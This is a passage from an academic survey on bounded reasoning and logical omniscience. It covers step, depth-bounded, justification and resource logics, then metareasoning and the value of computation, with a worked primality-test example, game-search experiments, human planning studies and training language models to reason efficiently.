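Bjerring and Skipper took the idea of counting steps from step logic, which Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis developed in the 1980s for computer programs that reason while time passes. In *Reasoning Situated in Time I* (1990), the agent's beliefs carry a time stamp, and whatever its rules yield from the beliefs at time i becomes a belief at time i + 1. If Alice starts at time 0 with p and the three conditionals, she has q at time 1, r at time 2 and s at time 3. The agent can also represent the current time, so it can notice an approaching deadline. A contradiction does no immediate damage, because the agent has no time to draw every conclusion from it and can stop relying on the contradictory beliefs once it notices them. A step in step logic is one tick of the clock, in which the agent applies its rules wherever they fit, so ten independent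 inferences may take no longer than one.

Ho Ngoc Duc (1997) also treated reasoning as change but did not track time. He objected to logics that avoid omniscience just by deleting axioms, because they lose the connection between knowing the premises and being able to find the conclusion. In his dynamic logic, an agent who knows the premises of a valid rule will know the conclusion if she thinks hard enough. The logic does not quantify "hard enough", so it does not distinguish a conclusion one step away from one a million steps away.

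Mai (2023), in *Realizing impossibilities*, models thinking as the elimination of worlds. When Alice realizes that φ, every impossible world in which φ is not true disappears. If she realizes that N is composite, the impossible world in the table goes at once and she knows s. The logic makes many principles of the following kind valid, for formulas that do not themselves mention knowledge or realizations:

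K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → [ψ]Kψ),

where [ψ] means "after the agent realizes that ψ". This captures how a person suddenly sees that something must be so. But it covers too much if the aim is to measure effort. Mai also proves that if φ is logically valid, then [φ]Kφ is valid, so a tautology with a very long shortest proof is one realization away, just like "N is prime or N is not prime". He leaves open how realizations are related to acts of inference.

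In *The Effort of Reasoning* (2018), Sonja Smets and Anthia Solaki model an agent with a limited capacity in several resources, such as time and memory. Each inference uses up some of that capacity, and the amount depends on the rule. One motive is that people find modus ponens much easier than modus tollens, which leads from A → B and ¬B to ¬A. If, for illustration, modus ponens took one unit of time and modus tollens two, an Alice with five units could work through her chain and have enough time left for one modus tollens. *The Logic of Fast and Slow Thinking*, by Solaki, Francesco Berto and Smets, connects this approach to psychologists' distinction between quick, automatic judgments and slow, deliberate reasoning. Assigning different amounts to different rules makes the models more realistic than a plain count of steps, but the amounts have to come from experiments, because logic does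 not determine them.

### Depth instead of length

Marcello D'Agostino's depth-bounded logics instead measure the difficulty of reasoning by how deeply an agent must nest temporary assumptions. In work with Marcelo Finger and Dov Gabbay (2013), he distinguished information an agent actually has from information she only supposes for the sake of argument. Steps such as modus ponens use only actual information and belong to depth 0. Arguing by cases belongs to depth 1, because she has to assume temporarily that A is true, see what follows, and then do the same for ¬A. If she makes a further assumption inside one of the cases, she is at depth 2, and so on.

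The example with 11 and 13 needs depth 1, provided Alice believes that at least one of them divides N. She supposes that 11 does and infers that N is composite. She then supposes that 11 does not, infers that 13 does, and again infers that N is composite. Since both suppositions lead to the same conclusion, she can accept it without assuming either. At depth 0 she cannot even establish "11 divides N or 11 does not divide N" without some initial information about 11.

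For each fixed depth, a computer can decide in polynomial time whether a conclusion follows, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. That power rises with the depth. Unlimited depth gives ordinary propositional logic, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. D'Agostino's approach thus gives a series of increasingly strong agents, each with a feasible amount of reasoning. Logicians have since applied the same depth limit to probability theory.

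This is compatible with the collapse argument. A depth-0 agent believes everything that follows by a chain of depth-0 steps, however long. She avoids omniscience because many classical proofs contain a temporary assumption, and making one is not a depth-0 step.

Depth therefore gives the wrong answer about Alice. Her chain of three inferences has depth 0, so a depth-0 agent in her position already believes that N is composite. A computer's run on known inputs is also a long chain of depth-0 steps, each fixing one value from values already known. If Alice's premises include N's digits and the complete wiring of a circuit that tests them for primality, the result follows at depth 0 before she has run the test. Depth better describes the eavesdropper who cannot factor a large number. To find the factors, he has to run a multiplication circuit backwards, from a known product to unknown inputs,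 and he will generally need to guess digits and see what follows. If some fixed depth were enough for products of every size, factoring would be possible in polynomial time, and no way to do that on an ordinary computer is known.

### A test based on the length of proofs

Sergei Artemov and Roman Kuznets proposed a general test for omniscience in *Logical Omniscience via Proof Complexity* (2006). Under their test, a logic is free of omniscience if, whenever a statement of the form "F is known" is valid, F has a proof whose length is at most polynomial in the length of that statement.

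Standard epistemic logic fails, given widely held assumptions in complexity theory, because it counts some valid formulas as known even though their shortest proofs are far longer than the formulas themselves. The statement that F is known, written KF, is only one symbol longer than F, so it can be far shorter than any proof of F.

Justification logic passes. In place of KF it has t:F, which means that t is a justification for F, and it combines justifications by the rule that if t justifies F → G and u justifies F, then t·u justifies G. Suppose x justifies p, while a, b and c justify the three conditionals in Alice's chain. Then the justification for s is

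c·(b·(a·x)),

with one dot for each use of modus ponens. A conclusion that takes a million steps needs a correspondingly long term, so the statement that someone knows it is about as long as the work of finding it out, and a short proof relative to the statement is always available.

The test shows whether a logic's notation keeps track of effort, but not whether any agent is ignorant of anything. Justification logic supplies suitable terms for every theorem of the corresponding logic of knowledge, so an agent who had all of them would be as omniscient as Hintikka's. A model of Alice must also limit the size of the terms she can handle, which brings back a budget.

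### Paying for evidence

Some recent logics give agents limited resources, but for something other than inference. Liang and Wáng (2025), in *Epistemic Skills Reasoning about Knowledge and Oblivion*, label each pair of worlds with the skills that are not enough to tell them apart. In one of their examples, a table of planets classifies both Mercury and Earth as small and near the Sun, but only Earth as having a moon. Someone who can judge only size and distance cannot tell the two planets apart. She can if she also learns to detect moons, but may no longer be able to if she loses that skill. Knowledge is still closed under implication, so the agent needs no extra skill to know whatever follows from what she knows.

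Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge on a Budget*, provide a more general framework. They represent a piece of evidence by the set of worlds it leaves open, and attach to it all the resources that are sufficient to obtain it. The formula F_a φ means that resource a is enough to obtain evidence for φ. Resources need not be numbers. They only have to form a semiring, an algebra with one operation for using two resources together and another for using either of two. Two of the axioms are

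F_a φ → F_ab φ and F_a φ ∧ F_b ψ → F_ab (φ ∧ ψ),

where ab stands for a together with b. In words, extra resources do no harm, and whoever can pay for two pieces of evidence separately can obtain both by paying for both.

The meaning of "together" depends on the resource. In one example, a robot explores a network of places, each of which reveals something about the whole network, such as how many neighbours that place has. Moving along a connection uses battery charge. If a trip that uses 5 units supplies evidence for φ and another that uses 3 supplies evidence for ψ, then 8 units are enough for both, so "together" means addition. The formulas give a sufficient amount, not necessarily the minimum, since a single trip through all the relevant places might use less. In another example, a device outputs a stream of zeros and ones. Someone who needs the first five digits for one purpose and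 the first three for another has to wait for only five digits, so "together" means taking the larger number. In both examples, "either" means taking the smaller number.

The framework also allows for objections, with separate budgets for finding support and for finding counterevidence. A claim is justified on budgets a and b if evidence obtainable with a supports it and no consistent evidence obtainable with b contradicts that support. Majer and colleagues suggest that unsubstantiated claims on social networks may be justified when both budgets are small, since people in a hurry find a little support and no objection that takes little effort to find. The same claim may be defeated by counterevidence found with a larger budget.

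Majer and colleagues prove strong completeness for several versions of the logic. This means that if a conclusion holds in every model where a set of premises holds, even an infinite set, the axioms and rules are enough to derive it from those premises. One version covers all their models. A second covers the models that meet three conditions. Tautologies require no resources, the strongest possible resource gives access to all evidence, and whatever is sufficient when a reasoner uses "either a or b" is also sufficient with a alone and with b alone. A third version adds the condition that resource requirements are the same in every world. It is still unknown whether a computer can always decide if a formula is valid, and how long that would take.

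Another rule matters more for logical uncertainty: if φ → ψ is provable, then F_a φ → F_a ψ is provable too. Evidence that settles N's digits, together with the axioms of arithmetic, therefore also settles whether N is prime, at no further cost. Majer and colleagues are aware of the issue, and their weakest logic allows tautologies to have a cost, because a mathematical proof can be hard. But the budget still covers only observation, not reasoning. Every tautology is true in all worlds, so the model has to give them all the same cost, however hard they are to prove. And since any evidence for anything is also sufficient for a tautology, that cost can never be higher than the cost of the least costly observation.

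### Knowing that a conclusion is within reach

Logics that count reasoning steps can express that Alice can find out in three steps that N is composite. This is useful to an outside observer, such as an engineer who wants to know whether a program could reach a dangerous conclusion before a deadline, but Alice herself needs to know which three steps to take.

Bjerring and Skipper's language has a second operator that makes the gap clear. [n]Bφ means that the agent believes φ after *any* n steps of reasoning. Since those steps may produce nothing new, they note that [n]Bφ is true exactly when she already believes φ. So ⟨3⟩Bs is true of Alice but [3]Bs is false. Suppose her rules are modus ponens and the rule that joins any two sentences with "and". Only one sequence of three steps reaches s, while over 13,000 just make new conjunctions and don't help her determine whether N is prime.

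An agent in step logic avoids choosing between steps by taking every available one at every tick. With the same two rules and the same four beliefs, it would have 21 beliefs after one tick, 447 after two and 199,816 after three, including the belief that N is composite. A designer can remove the rule for conjunctions or restrict it to sentences that matter, but deciding which sentences matter is the original problem. Assigning an amount of effort to each rule does not solve it either, because this only excludes the steps that require more effort than Alice has available. Whether she should put her next unit of effort into the alternating sum or into a division by 13 depends on how likely each is to change her bet and how much money the bet involves. The formulas contain neither quantity, whereas metareasoning starts from both.

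## Choosing the next computation by its expected value

Metareasoning treats Alice's choice between doing more arithmetic and placing her bet as a decision like any other. A computation is an action that uses resources, usually time, and may help her make a better choice in the world afterwards. If no result could change what she does, the computation is not worth even a small amount of those resources.

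The approach extends an older theory about when to gather evidence. *The Algorithmic Mind* (Icard, 2014) gives the example of a passenger choosing between two trains, only one of which goes to her appointment. Both will leave before she can read the timetable upstairs, so checking it guarantees that she arrives, but late. If arriving on time is worth 10 to her, arriving late 6 and missing the appointment 0, she should check whenever the likelier train has less than a 60% chance of being the right one.

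According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), J. E. Matheson and Good independently applied this reasoning to thinking itself in 1968. Matheson drew on Howard's theory of the value of information. Good, whose amended axiom lets probabilities change as people find proofs, wanted a chess program to examine a line of play only if doing so was likely to improve its next move. He later used the term "Type II rationality" for agents that choose optimally what to compute before they act.

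Horvitz's *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987) applied the idea to programs that advise doctors. In the worst case, exact probabilistic inference takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and a patient may not be able to wait. Horvitz separated the value of the medical decision from the losses involved in reaching it, which include the delay and the doctor's difficulty in understanding why the program made its recommendation. The net value of a computation is the improvement in the decision minus these losses. By this measure, a rough method can be better than an exact one, even for someone who accepts probability theory as the ideal.

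### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned these ideas into a general theory around 1990. In its simplest form, the value of a computation c is

VOC(c) = Σᵣ P(r) · maxₐ EU(a | r) − maxₐ EU(a) − cost(c).

Here r ranges over the possible results of the computation c, a ranges over the acts available in the world, and EU is expected utility. The first term is the expected utility of the best act after the computation, averaged over the results because Alice does not yet know which one she will get. The second term is the expected utility of the best act now.

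If we leave out the resources a computation uses, its expected value is never negative, because Alice can always ignore the result. It is positive only if some result would lead her to choose a different act. Icard notes exceptions to the rule that information does no harm, such as games in which the other players know what she has found out.

Subtracting a separate penalty for time is a simplification. *Rational Deployment of CSP Heuristics* (2011), which applies the theory to puzzle-solving programs, notes that this penalty can be separated from the value of the act only under certain assumptions. A fixed deadline violates the simplest of these, because a minute of thought may take nothing from the act's value before the deadline and all of it afterwards.

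The formula also needs a probability for each result before Alice carries out the computation. If she followed the classical rule and gave "N is prime" a probability of 0 or 1, no test could change her choice, so every computation would be worthless. She therefore has to treat the result of a calculation as uncertain, like the result of an experiment. For consistency, Icard also requires her present probability to equal the average of the probabilities she may have after the computation, weighted by how likely she is to reach each one. This means she can expect the computation to change her probability, but not to raise or lower it on average.

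This does not solve the problem of logical omniscience. Icard treats the choice of what to think about as a separate problem, and his analysis takes the probabilities as given. In Alice's case, it would use the 0.63% but not derive it. The modeller also has to supply the probability that a prime passes a test and the probability that a composite does.

### Eleven rounds of a primality test

Suppose Alice needs a prime number. Using N pays 1 if N is prime and −10 if it is composite, and discarding it pays 0. If p is her probability that N is prime, the expected utility of using it is

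p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10,

which is positive only if p is above 10/11, or about 91%. At 0.63% it is −9.93, so without further calculation she should discard N.

She can also run the Miller–Rabin test. Each round picks a random number below N, raises it to certain powers, and checks whether the remainders after dividing by N are consistent with N being prime. A prime always passes, and a composite passes with probability at most 1/4. For simplicity, this example assumes the probability is exactly 1/4 in every round, although it is far lower for most large composites. Each round costs 0.001.

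A single failure proves N is composite. Each pass quadruples the odds that N is prime, because a prime is four times as likely as a composite to pass.

| Rounds passed | Probability that N is prime | Best act now | Value of one more round, before cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63% | discard | 0 |
| 1 | 2.5% | discard | 0 |
| 2 | 9.3% | discard | 0 |
| 3 | 29% | discard | 0 |
| 4 | 62% | discard | 0 |
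| 5 | 87% | discard | 0.53 |
| 6 | 96.3% | use | 0.28 |
| 7 | 99.05% | use | 0.07 |
| 8 | 99.76% | use | 0.018 |
| 9 | 99.94% | use | 0.0045 |
| 10 | 99.985% | use | 0.0011 |
| 11 | 99.996% | use | 0.0003 |

After five passes, for example, the probability that N is prime is 86.7%, and Alice would still discard it. If she runs a sixth round, there is an 86.7% chance that N is prime and passes, and a 3.3% chance that it is composite and passes. She would use N if it passed and discard it for a payoff of 0 if it failed, so her expected payoff with the test is 0.867 − 10 × 0.033, or about 0.53. Without the test she would discard N and get 0, so the round is worth about 0.53 before subtracting its cost.

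From the sixth pass onwards she would use N even without another round, so another round helps only if it shows that N is composite. The expected benefit falls by a factor of about four with each pass. After ten passes it is 0.0011, just above the cost of a round. After eleven it is 0.0003, which is below that cost, so she should stop.

### Why looking one step ahead fails

At the start, though, a single round is worth nothing. A pass would raise the probability from 0.63% to 2.5%, still far below 91%, and a failure would only confirm that she should discard N. Net of the computation it uses, the round has a value of −0.001. An agent who evaluates one computation at a time would therefore discard N without testing it.

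Now consider the policy "stop at the first failure or after eleven passes". If N is prime, Alice gains 1 and pays for eleven rounds. If N is composite, it usually fails early, after an average of 1.33 rounds, and the chance that it passes all eleven is about one in four million. The policy's expected value from the outset is

0.00633 (payoff if N is prime) − 0.00139 (testing) − 0.000002 (accepting a composite) ≈ 0.005.

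Among 10,000 numbers that survive the four small divisions, she would find about 63 primes. Subtracting about 14 for testing leaves a net gain of about 49. The agent who looks one step ahead would discard all 10,000 and gain nothing.

Alice changes her decision only after six passes, so none of the first five can change it alone. Their value comes from making the later passes worth running. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), Russell and Wefald coined the term "single-step assumption" for evaluating a computation as if it were the last. They used the assumption to design a program for the board game Othello, but showed that it does not hold in general.

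The full definition of the value of computation avoids the error. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation c as the expected improvement in the decision from performing c and *continuing optimally*, minus the cost of the whole optimal sequence. By this definition, the first round has a net value of about 0.005. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) repeats the usual rule that an agent should stop thinking and act when no computation has positive value. Under this rule, Alice stops after eleven passes if she uses the full definition, but never starts if she uses the one-step definition.

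The full definition also determines whether Alice should divide N by 11 before running the test. If she looks only one step ahead, the division has no value, because she will discard N whether or not 11 divides it. But there is a 1 in 11 chance that 11 divides N, and she then avoids testing a composite, which saves 0.00133 on average. The division is therefore worth about 0.00012 before subtracting its own cost, or about an eighth of a round. Dividing by 11 is far less work than that, since one round of Miller–Rabin on a 300-digit number takes about a thousand multiplications of numbers that size. For a larger prime q, the value is about 0.00133/q, so beyond some prime the division is no longer worth doing.

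### Beliefs as states

The full definition presupposes an optimal continuation, which is what the agent is trying to find. Hay and colleagues deal with this difficulty by turning the whole problem into a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choices in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next.

In their version, the utilities of the available acts are random variables, and so is the result of each computation. A state is the list of results the agent has obtained so far, which determines her beliefs. In each state she can run a computation or stop. Each computation reduces her payoff by a fixed amount c and leads to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the results so far. When she stops, she receives the expected utility of the act that looks best at that point.

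For N, the state is just the number of rounds passed, or the fact that N has failed. The value of a policy is

E[utility of the act finally chosen − c × number of computations],

which is how the 0.005 for the eleven-pass policy was obtained. An agent can find the best policy by working backwards from states in which she should clearly stop.

The same form covers choices between different kinds of computation. In his 1967 reply to Savage, Hacking pointed out that scientists often use random simulation when an exact calculation would take too long. Icard turns this into a decision problem in which a scientist must report whether a road will be icy. The scientist initially gives ice a probability of 50%. Reporting ice is worth 15 if correct and −20 if not, while reporting no ice is worth 10 if correct and −25 if not.

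An exact calculation costs 2.5 and has a 40% chance of finishing. If it finishes, the scientist will be 90% sure of the answer. A simulation also costs 2.5 and always finishes, but it makes the scientist 75% sure. Finding out in advance whether the exact calculation will finish costs 1.

| Strategy | Expected value after costs |
|---|---|
| Report ice immediately | −2.5 |
| Attempt the exact calculation | −0.4 |
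| Run the simulation | 1.25 |
| Find out whether the exact calculation will finish, then run it or the simulation | 2.35 |

(Some of Icard's printed totals differ because of arithmetic slips, but the same strategy is best.) Finding out whether the calculation will finish gives the scientist no information about ice, but it is worth 1 because it prevents the scientist from spending 2.5 on a calculation that won't.

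### How this differs from a bandit problem

Many programs choose what to compute with a method taken from the bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payout rates. Each pull brings a reward and information about the machine, so the gambler has to balance playing machines that have paid well against trying machines that might be better. In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári used a bandit algorithm to decide which moves a game-playing program should simulate. Their method, UCT, became the core of MoGo, a successful program for the game of Go.

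Hay and colleagues argue that simulating moves is not a bandit problem. The gambler wins or loses money on every pull, but a program that simulates a terrible move loses only the time that any simulation takes. Bandit algorithms therefore spend too few simulations on actions that currently look bad. In Alice's case, using N has an expected utility of −9.93 at the start, yet the whole benefit of testing comes from examining this option. If she could learn about N only by using it, she would almost certainly lose 10 on the first try.

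Bandit algorithms also have no rule for stopping, because their designers assume an endless series of pulls. An agent choosing what to compute eventually has to stop and act.

Choosing computations also differs from bandit problems in how an agent can rank her options. John Gittins proved that in a bandit problem with independent machines and rewards discounted at a constant rate, each machine has an index that depends only on its own record, and the best policy is always to pull the machine with the highest index. Hay and colleagues show by a counterexample that such an index need not exist for computations.

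In their counterexample, action A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, action B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and a third action, C, has a known value. The agent can find out exactly what A or B is worth, with 0.2 deducted from her utility for each one she examines. If C is worth −2, examining A first improves on stopping at once by an expected 0.05, and examining B first by only 0.0125. If C is worth 1, examining B first gives the larger improvement, 0.2 against about 0.14. Changing C's value alone changes which action she should examine first, because a more valuable C is a better fallback if B turns out badly.

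### What the theorems establish

Hay and colleagues prove that looking one step ahead may make an agent stop computing too early, but never too late. If the one-step rule recommends another computation, the optimal policy also continues. In Alice's case, this applies to the sixth to eleventh rounds.

They also give a condition under which stopping by the one-step rule is optimal. If the rule stops in every state of a set that no computation can lead out of, the optimal policy stops in those states too. The states with at least eleven passes, together with those in which N has failed, form such a set, because another pass makes the next round worth even less and after a failure there is nothing left to find out. So Alice should stop after eleven passes. The condition does not apply to the states with fewer than five passes, because a run of passes leads out of them. In those states, direct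 calculation shows that continuing is worth more than discarding N, so the eleven-pass policy is optimal.

By another theorem, the expected number of computations under the optimal policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. Learning for certain whether N is prime would be worth 0.0063 to Alice at the outset, because in 0.63% of cases she would gain 1. The limit is therefore 6.3 rounds, and the eleven-pass policy uses about 1.4 on average.

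The limit does not apply to the actual number of rounds in a particular case. If N is prime, Alice spends 0.011 on testing it, which is more than perfect information was worth when she began. This is reasonable because by the time she runs the later rounds, she has good reason to think that N is prime, and the information is worth much more.

In some problems, there is no upper limit on how many simulations the optimal policy may run. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between an action that succeeds half the time and one that succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with both rates equally likely at first. If each simulation reduces the agent's utility by a small enough amount, the agent should continue whenever successes and failures are equal or differ by one. A success followed by a failure returns the agent to its initial beliefs, and this can happen any number of times.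 The optimal policy still stops eventually with probability 1.

They do find a limit on the number of simulations for a similar problem. One action is worth a known amount λ between 0 and 1, and the other succeeds at an unknown rate, with all rates equally likely beforehand. The optimal policy then uses at most λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations, where c is the cost of each simulation. If c is 0.001, this is never more than 247, so a computer can find the optimal policy by working backwards through about 31,000 combinations of successes and failures. The time this takes grows with 1/c², so dividing c by 10 makes it take about a hundred times as long.

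### Policies for larger problems

Working backwards through all the states soon becomes impractical as the number of actions and possible computations grows. The one-step rule, which Hay and colleagues call the myopic policy, requires little calculation but often stops computing far too early.

One proposed compromise is a "blinkered" policy, which considers any number of further computations as long as they all concern the same action. It requires that each computation provide information about only one action and that the actions be independent. The agent can then solve a separate problem for each action, comparing it with the current estimated value of the best alternative. The work grows only in proportion to the number of actions.

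The blinkered policy is optimal for N, because every computation concerns the same action, using N, and the policy can look ahead through all eleven rounds. Its estimate of a computation's value is never worse than the myopic policy's, but it can still be too low. When C is worth −2 in the example with three actions, the blinkered policy values starting with B at −0.2, because it considers only computations about B, and nothing the agent could learn about B alone would change her choice. The true value is 0.0125, because if B turns out to be worth only 0.25, she can go on to examine A.

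Both policies need prior probabilities, and a program choosing a move in Go may not have any that are suitable. For such cases Hay and colleagues derive an upper limit on the value of further simulations from the results so far. Let m be the average result of the action that looks best, and let x be the average result of another action after n simulations, with all results between 0 and 1. The value of simulating the other action further is then at most

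2(1 − m)/n × exp(−1.37 n(m − x)²)

per simulation. The limit falls quickly as n grows, and more quickly the further the action is behind. With averages of 0.6 and 0.4, it is about 0.001 after 50 simulations and 0.00003 after 100. The program simulates the action with the highest limit, with a similar formula for the action that currently looks best, and stops when every limit is below the cost of a simulation.

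This method suits a single choice between actions better than a game, where a move leads to further moves. Simulations of later positions serve a different purpose, which is to improve the estimate of the first move. Hay and colleagues had no better proposal than UCT for choosing these simulations, so they used their own method only to choose which first move to simulate. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) criticises this approach for treating each first move as having a fixed expected reward, although the reward depends on how the program will play afterwards.

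## How well metareasoning works in practice

A program that chooses its computations by their expected value should be able to match an ordinary program while doing less work. Games are a convenient test because the stronger program wins and a computer can count the positions each program examines.

### Othello

Russell and Wefald played their Othello program against alpha-beta search, the standard method for such games. Alpha-beta search looks ahead a fixed number of moves, assumes both players will choose well, and skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. Both programs used the same formula for scoring positions. Russell and Wefald's program won convincingly and examined far fewer positions, even though it relied on the single-step assumption.

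More detailed figures exist for a successor called MGSS2, which Russell described in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* around 1990. The original program had to examine all the replies to a position together, whereas MGSS2 can examine one and then decide whether another is worthwhile. For a move that is not currently the best, the expected benefit of examining it further is

∫ p(x)(x − α) dx, taken over all x above α,

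where α is the estimated value of the best move so far and p is the probability density of the other move's value after the computation. Values below α contribute nothing because they would not change the program's choice. Suppose that α is 0 and that the other move's new value will be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The benefit is about 0.083 if the expected value is −1, but only 0.0004 if it is −3. The program therefore spends most of its effort on moves that are close behind the best one.

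Evaluating the exact formula at every step would take too long, so Russell computed standard distributions in advance, stored them in tables and used approximations for the rest.

When alpha-beta looked two moves ahead, it and MGSS2 each won eight games. MGSS2 examined 9,280 positions and alpha-beta examined 44,866. When alpha-beta looked six moves ahead, MGSS2 won six games out of eight and examined 76,371 positions, about one for every 60 of alpha-beta's 4,640,323.

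Russell called these results preliminary. Eight games are too few to show that MGSS2 plays better, since a player evenly matched with its opponent would win at least six of them about 14% of the time. The difference in the number of positions examined is too large to be chance, but it doesn't measure the difference in time, because it leaves out the work of choosing which positions to examine. Plain alpha-beta was also later surpassed by Logistello, which used alpha-beta search with many refinements and played Othello much better than any human.

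### Dividing time between problems

Choosing every small step separately takes a lot of work. A designer can avoid much of it by treating a whole algorithm as a single computation and deciding only how long to run it. This suits anytime algorithms, which give an answer whenever the user interrupts them and usually give a better one the longer they run. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced these algorithms to planning research in 1988. To decide how long to run one, an agent needs the algorithm's performance profile, which gives answer quality as a function of running time.

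*Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) gives the example of a newspaper company that receives its orders at midnight and must plan delivery routes in three cities by 5 a.m. It has a default plan for each city, which an anytime algorithm can improve. With five hours, the company does best to spend three on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5. With six hours, it does best to spend all of them on the third city, which saves 4, so one extra hour changes the whole allocation.

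This could not happen if each minute spent on a city brought a smaller improvement than the last, because the company could then give each minute to the city where it would help most. Returns often diminish, but Conitzer and Sandholm point out two common exceptions. Many algorithms need a setup phase before they improve anything, and some start improving again after they switch to a different kind of search. Alice's primality test also has a slow start, since the first five passes do not change what she would do with N.

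A performance profile based on past runs may also not match the present one. Eric Hansen and Shlomo Zilberstein (2001) therefore used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the final states, to control an anytime algorithm while monitoring its progress. Whether to continue then depends on the quality of the current answer as well as the time. If the newspaper already has an excellent route for one city at 1 a.m., it can move on to another city, even if the algorithm usually needs until 3 a.m.

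### Simulations and the game of Go

Hay and colleagues tested their policies on an abstract problem before turning to a game. A program had to choose one of 25 actions with unknown success rates and could simulate any of them first. Its score was how far its chosen action fell short of the best one, plus a penalty for each simulation, so lower was better. Over 1,000 trials, the blinkered policy scored clearly better than all the others across a wide range of penalties. The myopic policy soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice, so it hardly improved when the penalty was reduced. UCB1, the bandit rule on which UCT is based, did worse than the blinkered policy even with a good stopping rule.

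For Go, they modified Pachi, a strong program, and played on a 9 × 9 board rather than the full 19 × 19. The modified program combined UCT with their upper limits on the value of a simulation, as Tolpin and Shimony had proposed. It stopped simulating at a fixed threshold and saved the unused simulations for later moves.

Hay and colleagues played this program against Pachi's own UCT engine in sets of 1,000 games. It won up to 64% of the games with 10,000 simulations per move. Its advantage was greatest at intermediate budgets. Stopping early led to bad moves when the program had very few simulations, and when it had a great many, the simulations it saved helped little later in the game.

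A score of 64% in 1,000 games is far beyond what chance would produce between equal players. But it was the best result from several settings, and the researchers had found the threshold of one millionth by trying different values in the same kind of game. In principle, the threshold should equal the value of one more simulation at a later move, but the researchers doubted that anyone could estimate this accurately. They also left out Pachi's more advanced engines, whose extra features would have obscured the effect they wanted to measure.

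### People planning a route

Psychologists cannot observe each step of a person's thinking, so one team designed a task in which mouse clicks represent the steps. In its first experiment, 95 participants guided a cartoon spider through a web, making three moves in each of 25 rounds. Each place they passed through added or subtracted 5 or 10 points, with all four amounts equally likely. The amounts were hidden, but before moving, participants could click to reveal them one at a time, starting with the places next to the spider. Each click caused a three-second delay, which served as the penalty for thinking.

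The researchers modeled the clicks as a metalevel decision process with over four billion states and computed the optimal policy for a range of costs. Participants averaged 0.92 points per round less than the best possible average for the number of clicks they made, and 4.94 points more than random clicking would have earned.

The optimal policy in this web mostly explores whichever path looks best so far. Participants did this with 81.5% of their clicks, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. Like the optimal policy, they tended to stop when one path was well ahead of the next best, but the size of the lead affected them less. The optimal policy best predicted the behavior of 45 participants, a simpler rule, always exploring the best-looking path, best predicted that of 41, and other rules best predicted that of the remaining nine.

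In a second experiment, with 298 participants, the researchers varied where the large gains and losses could occur. If these were all at the start of the paths, it made sense to check the first place on every path. If they were all at the end, it made sense to follow one path to its end before looking at another. Participants changed their approach accordingly.

A third experiment let 291 people click anywhere. When the largest amounts were at the end of the web, people tended to look there first and work backwards. When the amounts were similar everywhere, they still preferred to work forwards. In that condition, 92.4% of their clicks came after they had revealed the preceding place, compared with 75.5% for the optimal policy, though this habit hurt their results very little. In a fourth experiment, 93 people planned road trips by typing city names to look up hotel prices, and again they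 mostly searched forwards.

Across the experiments, the optimal policy predicted people's behaviour better than flexible combinations of known rules of thumb in seven of eight environments. The one-step policy generally did badly at both earning points and predicting behaviour. This suggests that people can recognise the value of a step that is useful only if they take further steps, as Alice must when she starts testing N.

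The experiments are less informative about logical uncertainty, because clicking on a circle removed empirical uncertainty: it revealed a number that participants could not have worked out by thinking. The researchers accept that their task could be described as a search for information. The screen also kept every revealed amount in view, so participants did not need to remember them. Chess is closer to Alice's situation, because all the information is on the board. Evan Russek and colleagues (2022) reported that the time people spend thinking in online chess reflects the value of computation.

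### Teaching language models when to reason

A language model can often answer a difficult question more accurately if it first writes out a chain of intermediate reasoning. Each token of that chain, a word or part of a word, takes computing time, and on an easy question the effort may be wasted. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, Nicolò De Sabbata and colleagues trained models to reason at length only where it helps. They gave each chain of reasoning z the reward

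R = log P(y | z, x) − log P(y | x) − γ × (number of tokens in z),

where x is the question, y is the correct answer, and P is the probability that the model assigns to the answer. The first two terms measure how much the reasoning helps, and the last is its cost. With γ at 0.1, as in their experiments, 14 extra tokens cancel out a fourfold increase in the probability of the correct answer.

For each training question, the model wrote four chains. The researchers kept those with an above-average reward, trained the model on them and repeated the process for five rounds. The questions covered school science, common sense, arithmetic and logical deduction. The researchers tested two small models from Meta's Llama family, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. They compared their method with an earlier one, STaR, which trains a model on chains that lead to correct answers, whatever their length.

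| Method | Accuracy, 3B model | Tokens, 3B model | Accuracy, 8B model | Tokens, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer immediately | 33.5% | 0 | 45.8% | 0 |
| Reason when prompted | 34.8% | 262 | 56.4% | 254 |
| STaR | 47.4% | 223 | 61.9% | 215 |
| Reward for value of computation | 50.1% | 171 | 63.5% | 146 |

The new method used 23% fewer tokens than STaR on the smaller model and 32% fewer on the larger. Its accuracy was slightly higher, but each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so that difference may be due to chance.

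A model's average reasoning length can fall without the model learning when to reason, so De Sabbata and colleagues compared questions that a model could answer correctly without reasoning with those it could not. The smaller model used 50% fewer tokens on the easy questions than on the hard ones (72 versus 145), compared with 34% fewer under STaR, an older training method. For the larger model, the difference was 36.0%, compared with 35.9% under STaR. The larger model therefore learned to reason more briefly, but was no more selective than it would have been under STaR.

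Results were also mixed on exam questions unlike those in training. The new method again used far fewer tokens than STaR. Accuracy rose from 27.0% to 29.5% for the smaller model and fell from 40.2% to 36.4% for the larger one, but the margins of error overlap in both cases.

The training also departs from the theory. Since log P(y | x) is the same for all four chains written for a question, it cancels out when the researchers compare each reward with the average. The method therefore selects the better chains for each question without checking whether the best of them is worth more than answering immediately, which a metareasoner in Russell and Wefald's sense would check first.

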